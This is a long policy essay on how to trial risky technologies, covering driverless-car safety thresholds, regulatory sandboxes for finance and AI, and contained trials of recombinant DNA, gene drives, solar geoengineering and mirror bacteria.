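Human drivers kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, so keeping a safer car off the road also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, estimated the number of these deaths. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars early saved more lives over the short term in most of the 500 scenarios they ran, and waiting never led to fewer deaths over the long term.

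RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and account for 80% of miles within 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

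Most of that difference arises in later years, because an early launch gives people more time to adopt the cars and gives the cars more miles from which to improve. Their small safety advantage at the start contributes very little. If cars that were 10% safer carried 5% of traffic, they would prevent about 200 of 40,000 deaths a year. If test fleets and simulations could improve the cars just as quickly, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths. RAND's model calculates deaths from rates of adoption and improvement that the user supplies, and RAND says the model does not predict those rates.

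The policy also depends on knowing when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. Showing this from deaths alone would take about 22 billion miles of driving, so a regulator would have to rely on injuries, simulations and judgement. A car that seemed 10% safer might be more dangerous than a human driver.

Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could bring the industry to a halt, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. What happened to Cruise makes that warning look sensible. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the report.)

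Waymo's cars now seem to have more than 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. A regulator who had required a 75% reduction from the start could reasonably allow the cars on those streets today, but most of the evidence exists only because regulators allowed them earlier.

### Bystanders and cities

The RAND calculation counts lives but leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it. A volunteer in a drug trial signs a consent form, and a Waymo passenger at least chooses to get in. The pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had made no such choice. A company that tests on public streets endangers people who get neither a ride nor a share of the profit, and who can avoid the trial only by staying off those streets.

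One answer to the objection that bystanders have not consented to driverless cars is that they do not consent to other people's driving either. Pedestrians already share the road with learners and drunk drivers, and Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are much less likely to injure them. If every bystander had to consent, no new vehicle could use a public road.

I think that is right but incomplete, because it relies on evidence that did not exist when the trials began. Pedestrians in the first trials faced a risk that nobody could estimate. Even if driverless cars injure fewer people overall, they may injure someone a human driver would have missed. Getting consent from each person at risk is impractical, so the case for the trials has to rest on a public decision, strict early limits, open reporting of crashes and prompt compensation for anyone hurt.

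In California, the state decides whether driverless cars may operate in a city. San Francisco could object to the August 2023 expansion of driverless service but could not block it, although the city's fire crews had to deal with stalled cars. After Waymo cars struck animals in the city, Jackie Fielder, a member of its governing board, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities (eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*).

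The state has good reasons to keep control. Taxi journeys cross city boundaries, and a company could not easily follow dozens of different rules in one urban area. A city might also ban the cars after one shocking incident, even if they were preventing many ordinary injuries. But city officials often notice problems that crash statistics leave out, such as a blocked fire station or a bus stuck behind a stalled car.

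The 2026 rules give cities a limited role. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Neither power lets a city limit the number of driverless cars on its streets, but the DMV can do that to protect public safety. It could tie each increase in a company's fleet to the number of emergency calls its cars had obstructed, using the fire department's count instead of the company's.

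## Whether sandboxes teach regulators or mainly help firms

A regulatory sandbox should reduce problems like California's trouble in getting Cruise's crash video, because officials and firms stay in regular contact while few people use the product. Economists have measured the benefits to firms fairly well. There is much less evidence about what regulators learn, and it comes mostly from interviews and case studies.

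### Capital, survival and patents

The strongest evidence for sandboxes comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's original scheme in Britain. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a 10% chance would become 15%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

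Simply comparing firms that apply to a sandbox with firms that don't would mislead, because those that apply may be more promising. The regulator admitted firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), also compares sandbox firms with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. Both comparisons gave an increase of about 15%, or roughly $700,000.

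Later entrants are a good comparison group because they also wanted to enter and met the regulator's criteria. The result could still be misleading if firms tended to apply just before raising money. The researchers found no sign that early and late entrants had followed different trends beforehand, although they could check only what their data recorded.

The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and had become small and statistically insignificant by the fourth. A test lasts about six months, so investors were responding largely to a firm's admission rather than its final results. Cornelli and colleagues think admission certified a firm's quality. Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who would have known least about the firm. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which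 suggests that the regulator's legal advice was valuable too.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and found that firms did no better after entering it. The 38 sandbox firms in its funding comparison raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for similar firms outside. But they had raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and in 16.2% afterwards. This suggests that sandbox firms raised money more often than the others because the regulator had chosen better firms.

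The small sample does not easily explain the disagreement. After adjustment for industry and date, the estimate was a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. A 50% increase on 19.6% would be a rise of nearly 10 points, which is above that range. Hellmann and colleagues think differences between the two statistical models may partly explain the disagreement. A regulator with more qualified applicants than places could settle the question by choosing among them at random, since the accepted and rejected applicants would then differ only by chance.

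Other start-ups may benefit as well. When a firm entered the sandbox, more high-growth companies started up in its industry two to three quarters later, and companies outside the sandbox raised more money after four quarters. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that newcomers imitate solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, a British crowdfunding platform agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same. This evidence is weaker than a direct test, because the results were significant at only some time lags and firms may have entered the sandbox from industries that were about to grow anyway.

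Neither study measures whether customers were harmed or whether the rules improved. The funding data would look the same whether a firm attracted investors because it had a better product, because free legal advice saved it money, or because lighter rules let it profit at its customers' expense.

### What regulators can learn without a live test

A United Nations working group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance interviewed more than 40 regulators for *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019). They concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Singapore's financial regulator, for example, gave guidance to 140 organisations that had asked for help in connection with its sandbox. Forty applied, and about 30 of those either withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox, which left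 about ten, or 7% of the original 140.

Advising firms also takes fewer resources than running a sandbox. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. One developing country spent 18 months on the design alone, and a regulator in a rich country used the equivalent of ten full-time staff to run its scheme. Around a quarter of regulators seem to have launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted one. By 2019 sandboxes worldwide had supported about 100 firms, while a single Dutch advice office had answered questions from around 600.

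Those numbers are a good reason to set up an advice office first. They are less useful for deciding whether to run a trial, because many of the questions were about the law. An official can tell a firm over the phone whether it needs a licence, but neither can learn from a conversation how many customers will misunderstand the product.

The clearest example of a live test that changed a rule comes from Malaysia. Its law required companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard for people in rural areas to open accounts online. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British money transfer company, try remote checks in its sandbox. The bank then amended the rule so that all remittance providers could identify customers from selfies and other remote evidence.

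According to the UN and Cambridge account, customers liked the service and the central bank was comfortable with its efficiency. But identity checks exist mainly to stop fraud and money laundering, so the most useful evidence would be how many false identities got through remotely compared with in person. Without that comparison, the case shows that a sandbox can lead to a new rule, but not that the new rule works as well as the old one.

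### Allen's critique

The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that the firms in a sandbox are a poor sample to learn from. Firms choose whether to apply, and regulators choose among the applicants, often without clear criteria. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing law have no reason to apply, nor do firms that claim the law doesn't cover them, so officials learn little about either group.

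This matters more when a regulator changes a rule for everyone than when it assesses whether one company's product is safe. WorldRemit had a strong reason to check identities carefully while the central bank was watching, but other companies using the new rule might be less careful.

Allen also worries that officials become sponsors of the firms they admit. A regulator that hears mostly from an industry may come to see the world as the industry does, which Allen calls cognitive capture. A sandbox adds to this danger because the agency has publicly chosen a firm and will look bad if the firm fails. Officials may then be reluctant to tell other regulators about the firm's problems. A partial remedy would be to have one team advise the firm and a second team, which had no part in admitting it, judge the results.

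Allen points out that regulators can learn about technology by talking to firms, without relaxing any rules. They can learn how a product works and what its makers intend this way, but less about effects that appear only in use, which they may need to grant a waiver to observe. Allen's argument is therefore strongest against waivers that the regulator does not need in order to answer a specific question.

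Allen extends the criticism to AI, arguing in part that generative AI brings too few benefits to justify the risk. Allen cites, among other evidence, a 2024 model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". AI systems have improved so much since then that such examples are now weak evidence, but the objections about selection and sponsorship do not depend on them.

### Sharing a test across borders

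If regulators in several countries tested a product together, each could learn from the others' results. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators, tried this twice. In a 2019 pilot, 44 firms applied to 17 regulators, and eight of the firms began to prepare test plans. None of the eight produced a plan that satisfied every country involved, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

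For their second attempt at cross-border testing, the regulators created a single application form and gave each firm one lead regulator. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live tests, according to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022). A firm had to meet the separate criteria of every regulator it applied to, and some firms applied to more than a dozen. Some regulators also required a licence or a licensed local partner, and many applicants had neither. Other applicants had only an early idea and nothing to test.

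Both products that reached live tests were tools for regulators. Bedrock AI's software searched company documents for signs of fraud or other trouble, and did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. The other firm developed a template for reporting on environmental and social risks. Regulators learned about tools they might use themselves, but not about how a new financial product affects consumers in different countries. Allen reports that there has been no further round.

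### Canada's lasting exemptions

A sandbox is supposed to be temporary. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how Canadian securities regulators treated online platforms for trading and storing cryptocurrency. The regulators admitted platforms to a sandbox under individual waivers, each with its own terms, and continued to supervise them through individual waivers after they left. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating that way.

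The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation, and regulators did not always enforce them. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, although they had said publicly that this breached the terms. A new company could not have been sure from its competitors' waivers what it would have to do.

The waivers did protect customers in one important way, by reducing the risk that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' money, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019. But Sarro found that regulators tended to act only when a danger resembled a familiar one from traditional finance, or after serious harm had drawn public attention. A sandbox should be most useful for finding unfamiliar dangers before they cause serious harm.

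Individual exemptions were still in use in 2026. One platform sells its crypto contracts under a decision dated 25 March 2026, according to Newton's *Crypto Asset Statement The Sandbox SAND* (the Sandbox in the title is a cryptocurrency). As a result, customers lack the usual statutory right to sue for damages if that statement misleads them.

This evidence comes from one industry in one country, but the reasons could apply elsewhere. Once a platform has thousands of customers, ending its waiver would force it to shut down or move them, while writing a general rule takes years and invites opposition, so renewing the waiver is easier. Requiring the regulator to propose a general rule by a deadline, or explain publicly why it can't, might be a better safeguard than an expiry date on the waiver, which officials can extend.

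### What AI sandboxes have produced

The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including some that test AI alongside other technologies. The Initiative counted 31 in 2025. Companies increasingly treat participation as a "badge of honor", and British investors seem to have viewed financial start-ups' participation in much the same way. But products developed in sandboxes are often hard to bring into real use.

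#### Germany

Germany simulated a sandbox under the EU AI Act before it had to open a real one. The federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse began the seven-month project in May 2025 with two medical device companies. The participants tested neither product, because both were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use, according to the agency's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*.

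The officials worked instead on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device and data protection law. Each company received a report with recommendations and a plan for its next steps. The authorities learned how to run a sandbox better. For instance, they recommend checking that a company has suitable data before admitting it, and attaching a publishable summary to each final report.

The project's final report mentions no change to a rule, and lists how to get findings to lawmakers as an unanswered question. Part of the difficulty is that the officials who run a German sandbox cannot amend the AI Act themselves and have to persuade the federal government or the European Union to do it. Malaysia's central bank supervised its test and amended the rule afterwards, which made it much easier to act on the result.

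#### Zurich

The Swiss canton of Zurich received 24 proposals for the second phase of its AI sandbox, which ran from 2024 to 2026. It started eight projects and finished five, which it describes in *Build & Share*.

| Project | Tested in real use? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Software that writes up medical notes | No, because of strict rules on patient data in public hospitals | Guidelines on data protection and on when such software counts as a medical device |
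| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Yes | A method for assessing AI diagnostic products, and an open-source platform |
| Checks on building permit applications | Yes | A prototype for solar panels, heat pumps and charging stations |
| Sensors on a railway bridge | Yes | Estimates of how much longer the bridge will last |
| Robots that inspect industrial sites | No, because nobody could find a test partner | An analysis of EU law on AI and machinery |

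Some of these results could help a regulator decide which checks to automate. In the permit project, ordinary rule-based software worked better than generative AI when the requirements were clear, and AI models differed significantly in how well they read plan drawings.

The sandbox also produced new guidance on software for medical notes. More than ten start-ups discussed the software with the data protection authority, and the canton says hospitals and medical practices now use the resulting recommendations. The project produced them without a live test, which fits the finding from the financial sandboxes that advice can settle many legal questions.

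The effect on law is less clear. The permit project contributed to the cantonal government's reply to a parliamentary request about AI in building permits. The canton also says the sandbox helped persuade it to spend more on supporting AI, and helped persuade the Swiss federal government to adopt sandboxes as a policy tool. These decisions promote AI and sandboxes, but the canton does not name any legal requirement that changed because of a test. Its economic affairs department runs the scheme, so the canton is likely to describe the results favourably.

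Zurich grants no exemptions from the law, which avoids the Canadian problem but limits what anyone can learn. For example, the medical notes project could not show how the software performed with patients in a public hospital. The canton now wants lawmakers to consider allowing some tests outside existing law under strict supervision.

#### Britain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. Products in its first phase included software that drafts part of a radiologist's report. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) describes a new branch for mental health technology, which the agency opened on 23 November 2026. The branch has only begun to take applications, so it has no test results that could have changed a rule.

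Its design is promising in one respect, because officials can discover flaws in their methods before they use them to judge a real product. The MHRA will work with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments. NICE will use the project to test its own methods for evaluating AI, separately from its live decisions.

Allen's point about selection applies strongly here. The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Only some of those chatbots count as medical devices. A company whose chatbot falls outside the rules has little reason to apply, even if millions of people confide in it. The agency could therefore learn a lot about carefully designed therapy products but very little about the chatbots most people use.

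The Financial Conduct Authority has also run AI Live Testing since 2025, a scheme in which it helps groups of firms check AI systems they plan to use with customers. Participants include NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The authority said at the outset that it did not intend to write new rules for AI, so anything it learns is more likely to appear in its guidance and supervision. The number of firms in a cohort doesn't show whether the regulator has learned anything. Better evidence would be guidance that officials had revised, or had decided to keep, because of a particular test.

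### How to tell whether a regulator has learned

Singapore's regulator describes its sandbox as a way to test rules as well as products. Officials begin with a question about a rule, such as whether a new kind of firm needs to follow it. By the end of the test, they should be able to confirm, change or drop the rule.

A regulator learns at least as much from discovering that a rule prevents serious harm as from discovering that it is useless. If 20 tests in a row all led to looser rules, either the rules were unusually bad or officials would have loosened them regardless of the results.

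Officials can make it easier to judge whether a sandbox taught them anything by committing in advance to how they will use the results. Suppose a state wants to know whether a doctor needs to approve every prescription renewal made by AI. Before the test, it could publish the rate of dangerous errors above which it would keep requiring approval, and the lower rate at which it would propose dropping the requirement for every company. Afterwards, it would publish the results and its decision, even if the test went badly. Anyone could then check whether the decision followed from the evidence.

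Regulators could also measure harm the way economists have measured funding, by recording complaints, losses and injuries at every sandbox firm and comparing early entrants with firms waiting to enter. Suppose each firm has 200 customers, 1% of whom would normally complain, and the sandbox doubles that rate. At one firm, four complaints instead of two could easily be chance. Across 118 firms, the number admitted to the British sandbox in its first five groups, there would be 472 complaints instead of 236, which would be very hard to attribute to chance. Regulators would need to keep recording after firms left the sandbox, because some losses take years to appear.

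It would also help to know whether the live test taught officials anything they could not have learned through advice and consultation. Utah, for example, could have asked doctors and pharmacists for their objections to particular medicines before any patient used its AI prescribing system.

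## Technologies whose trials may not stay confined

A regulator can end a sandbox test by telling the firm to stop serving customers. If a technology spreads by itself, that order might come too late, and the trial could cause the harm it was supposed to measure on a small scale.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Molecular biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then discussed the hazards until midnight, as Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and infect people.

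In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one was giving bacteria types of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. The moratorium was voluntary and was to last only until an international meeting had assessed the risks. That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

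Scientists could hardly find out whether the experiments were dangerous without doing some of them. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, asked how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). To limit the risk, the meeting adopted the principles that every experiment's design should include containment and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*).

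The scientists agreed on four levels of physical containment, according to *CRISPR as agent*. The lowest required little more than careful laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks and filtered air. They also recommended biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

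Two independent barriers are much stronger than one. If one bacterium in a million got out of the room, and one in a hundred million of those survived outside, only one in 100 trillion would do both. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so the chance of even one survivor outside would be about 1%. American guidelines later used one in a hundred million as the survival limit for one class of weakened bacteria.

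*Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the scientists who recommended the first containment levels expected to estimate risks by intuition and revise the levels as they learned more. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. Scientists then tested one of the original fears in a maximum-containment laboratory. They fed and injected mice with weakened bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and the mice did not become infected. The agency relaxed its rules substantially from 1979, and most routine experiments soon needed only ordinary precautions.

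In the Asilomar case, a short prohibition could become a staged system because the pause was narrow, had a clear end, and affected a small number of laboratories that mostly wanted to comply. More importantly, researchers could use contained experiments to learn about risks outside the laboratory. The dispute continued, but according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, it sometimes shifted to whether the precautions were proportionate and, later, whether they were affordable or convenient. Asilomar is weaker evidence that containment would have stopped a real epidemic, because the feared bacteria turned out to be much less dangerous than expected.

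### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit. An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random, so an altered gene normally reaches half of its young. A typical drive carries instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to the matching place on the partner chromosome. The cells that make eggs and sperm repair the cut by copying the drive into it. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so almost all the young can inherit it.

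Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. A drive could spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite, or one that makes their population collapse.

Suppose the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm, and mosquitoes mate at random. A mosquito passes on a drive-free gene only if it inherited the drive from neither parent, so the drive-free share of the gene pool is squared in each generation. If the drive's initial share is *q*, its share after *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(2ⁿ).

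| Generation | Ordinary gene, starting at 1% | Drive, starting at 1% | Drive, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 1% | Nearly 100% | 34% |
| 16 | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With an ideal gene drive, making the release a hundred times smaller delays the spread by fewer than seven generations, which is only months for malaria mosquitoes. Real drives would spread less well because copying sometimes fails, carriers may be weaker, some mosquitoes have DNA that the enzyme cannot cut, and a very small release may die out by chance. But a regulator still can't rely on a small release staying small in the way it can rely on a trial of 250 patients staying at 250.

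### Testing mosquitoes in stages

GeneConvene's *How will mosquitoes with gene drive be tested?* describes the four phases, similar to those of drug trials, that the World Health Organization recommends for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and indoor cages. Phase 2 moves to large outdoor cages or to places isolated by geography or climate. In phase 3, researchers release mosquitoes into the open and can measure whether fewer people catch the targeted disease. Phase 4 monitors the mosquitoes once they are in general use. Moving to the next phase requires approval from regulators and agreement from the communities hosting the trial.

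GeneConvene says the phases of testing a self-sustaining drive may be more realistically seen as "a continuum of expanding releases". Cage trials can test whether the drive spreads and whether the captive population collapses, but not what would happen to the animals that eat mosquitoes or whether a competing species would move in. Finding that out requires an open release, and the drive might spread across the region from the first one without anyone deciding to expand the trial. An island comes closest to allowing a small outdoor trial, although a boat or a strong wind could still carry mosquitoes to the mainland.

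Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by starting with mosquitoes whose altered genes will die out. *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* reports broad agreement among scientists that field tests should begin with sterile or otherwise self-limiting males, which do not bite, and that tests of gene drives should begin in physical confinement. If a gene without a drive halves the number of young its carriers raise, its share falls by about half in each generation, so a gene that started at 1% would fall below 0.01% after seven generations.

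Another design splits the drive in two. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes a mosquito strain, made in a contained Tanzanian laboratory, that strongly inhibits malaria parasites taken from infected children. Its antimalarial genes are inherited more often than normal only when a second strain supplies the Cas9 enzyme. If both strains were released, the Cas9 gene would follow ordinary inheritance, so it would not become more common by itself. If it weakened its carriers, it would gradually disappear, and the antimalarial genes would lose their inheritance advantage.

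Transmission Zero, the research programme behind this strain, also plans to start its field trials by releasing mosquitoes with the antimalarial change but no drive. It would add the drive only if that change proved safe and effective, according to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. The first trials could begin in early 2027. The programme hopes to start population-wide drive trials by 2030 (Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria*).

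This order is good because a faulty antimalarial gene would then die out instead of spreading. But whether the malaria parasite would evolve resistance remains an important question until the last step, because a few thousand modified mosquitoes put far less pressure on the parasite to evolve than a region in which every mosquito carried the gene.

### Burkina Faso and the vote on a moratorium

Target Malaria, a research consortium, was following this approach in Burkina Faso, where it had worked since 2012. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies granted it permits. An ethics committee and the villages involved had also agreed. On 11 August the consortium released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). They were modified to father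 almost only sons but carried no gene drive.

A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced it had ended the project, according to Target Malaria (2025). Officials sealed the facilities holding the mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

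The government could reverse its decision quickly because the mosquitoes had no gene drive. If they had carried a self-sustaining one, the mosquitoes outside would have kept breeding even after officials sealed the buildings. The episode also shows that technical confinement does not guarantee political support. The team had the required permits and local consent, but the government stopped the project within two weeks of the release. A government that might change its policy has good reason to avoid a trial it cannot reverse.

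Two months later, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium at their congress in Abu Dhabi. One draft of IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) asked members to consider only releases not involving modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread in nature, and it named gene drives. That wording would allow sterile insects but probably not the fertile males released in Burkina Faso.

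The motion for a moratorium failed (IUCN 2025), by one vote according to GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. Members instead adopted a policy on synthetic biology with 88% support, according to *Innovation Wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, a group that opposed the moratorium. Neither decision could bind governments.

Governments have more authority under the UN biodiversity treaty, but its 2024 guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives is voluntary (Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024)). In October 2026, governments adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment for modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)).

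By August 2026 nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, and Target Malaria had no releases planned in Uganda, according to Think Global Health. Equatorial Guinea was considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. Work on other genetically modified mosquitoes continues, including a new study in Djibouti (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*).

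Think Global Health calls for independent, African-led groups to evaluate gene drives instead of the developers, and for the rules for stopping a trial to be public from the start. This would make the results easier to trust, but it would not settle who must consent, since mosquitoes can cross into countries that never approved the trial. I expect neighbouring countries to want a say before the first release of a self-sustaining drive, because their later objections could not stop it from spreading.

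### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. A small trial is easy to confine, but it can't reveal the main risks of full-scale use.

Harvard researchers planned a small trial called SCoPEx. They would have released up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measured how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the organisers cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

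Releasing two kilograms of chalk would have harmed nobody, and the measurements could have improved models of how particles clump together or affect ozone. But researchers would have learned almost nothing about rainfall in India or harvests in West Africa, which depend on how the whole climate responds.

To see how large an informative test would have to be, suppose the Earth's average temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cooling of *d* degrees at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16 × (0.1/*d*)² years with the particles and as many without them. A cooling of 0.01°C would take about 1,600 years of each to detect, and a cooling of 0.1°C would take 16. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about 0.5°C, enough to show up within a year. (The formula treats each year as independent and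 ignores the warming trend, so a real test would be harder.)

Cooling the planet by 0.1°C might take a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, half a billion times the mass of the planned Harvard release. A programme of that size lasting 16 years would be a deployment, even if it were called a trial. Changes in regional rainfall would take longer than that to detect, because rainfall varies more from year to year than temperature does.

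Stopping also becomes harder as the programme grows, which is a physical example of the Collingridge dilemma. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the effects of a brief test would soon end. But if a programme had offset a degree of warming for decades, stopping it suddenly would bring back much of that warming within a few years.

Opponents of the Swedish flight worried more about where the research would lead than about the balloon itself. Small experiments can build expertise, careers and funding that make deployment more likely, and the prospect of artificial cooling may weaken efforts to cut emissions. Supporters reply that some government may one day use the technology in an emergency, and that it would be better to know beforehand how the particles behave.

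In the United States, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which opposes such bans. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification in the latest session, and one passed. Florida's law forbids releasing any substance if the "express purpose" is to change the weather, the climate, the temperature or the strength of sunlight. The law is flawed as a precaution because it bans releases based on their purpose, regardless of their size. Releasing a few kilograms to change the climate is as illegal as releasing a million tonnes. Releases of either size are also still legal across the state line.

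International restrictions are looser. In 2010, parties to the UN biodiversity treaty adopted a non-binding decision against geoengineering that could harm biodiversity, but exempted small, controlled scientific studies. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that international law weighs against using solar geoengineering. Someone could accept that conclusion and still support a two-kilogram experiment or better instruments for detecting another country's programme. Kushnir's *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) suggests that engineered particles could help develop the measuring tools that any decision would need.

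### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years.

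In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would not be extremely dangerous. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

They reasoned that living things defend themselves with molecules that recognise other molecules by shape. Immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down, so it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside it, and many predators would struggle to digest it. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

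One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. Many scientists take this seriously, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and an engineer could modify the bacterium to use ordinary sugar. Critics also worry that restrictions would hold back useful work on mirror molecules, such as medicines that could last longer in the body because enzymes would break them down slowly. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds, even though the synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it.

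A sealed laboratory would reduce the danger, but containment would have to work every time. If 20 laboratories kept mirror bacteria for 30 years, each with a one in a thousand chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 45%. The ruin argument applies unusually well here, because a single escape could be ruinous and nobody knows how to recall a bacterium. A successful experiment would also show others how to make mirror bacteria.

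Scientists can learn a good deal without taking that risk. Mirror proteins and sugars cannot reproduce, so researchers can safely test whether immune cells respond to them. If immune cells recognised mirror molecules well, the case for a ban would weaken. These tests would not show how a whole organism would behave in a forest, but no responsible experiment could show that either.

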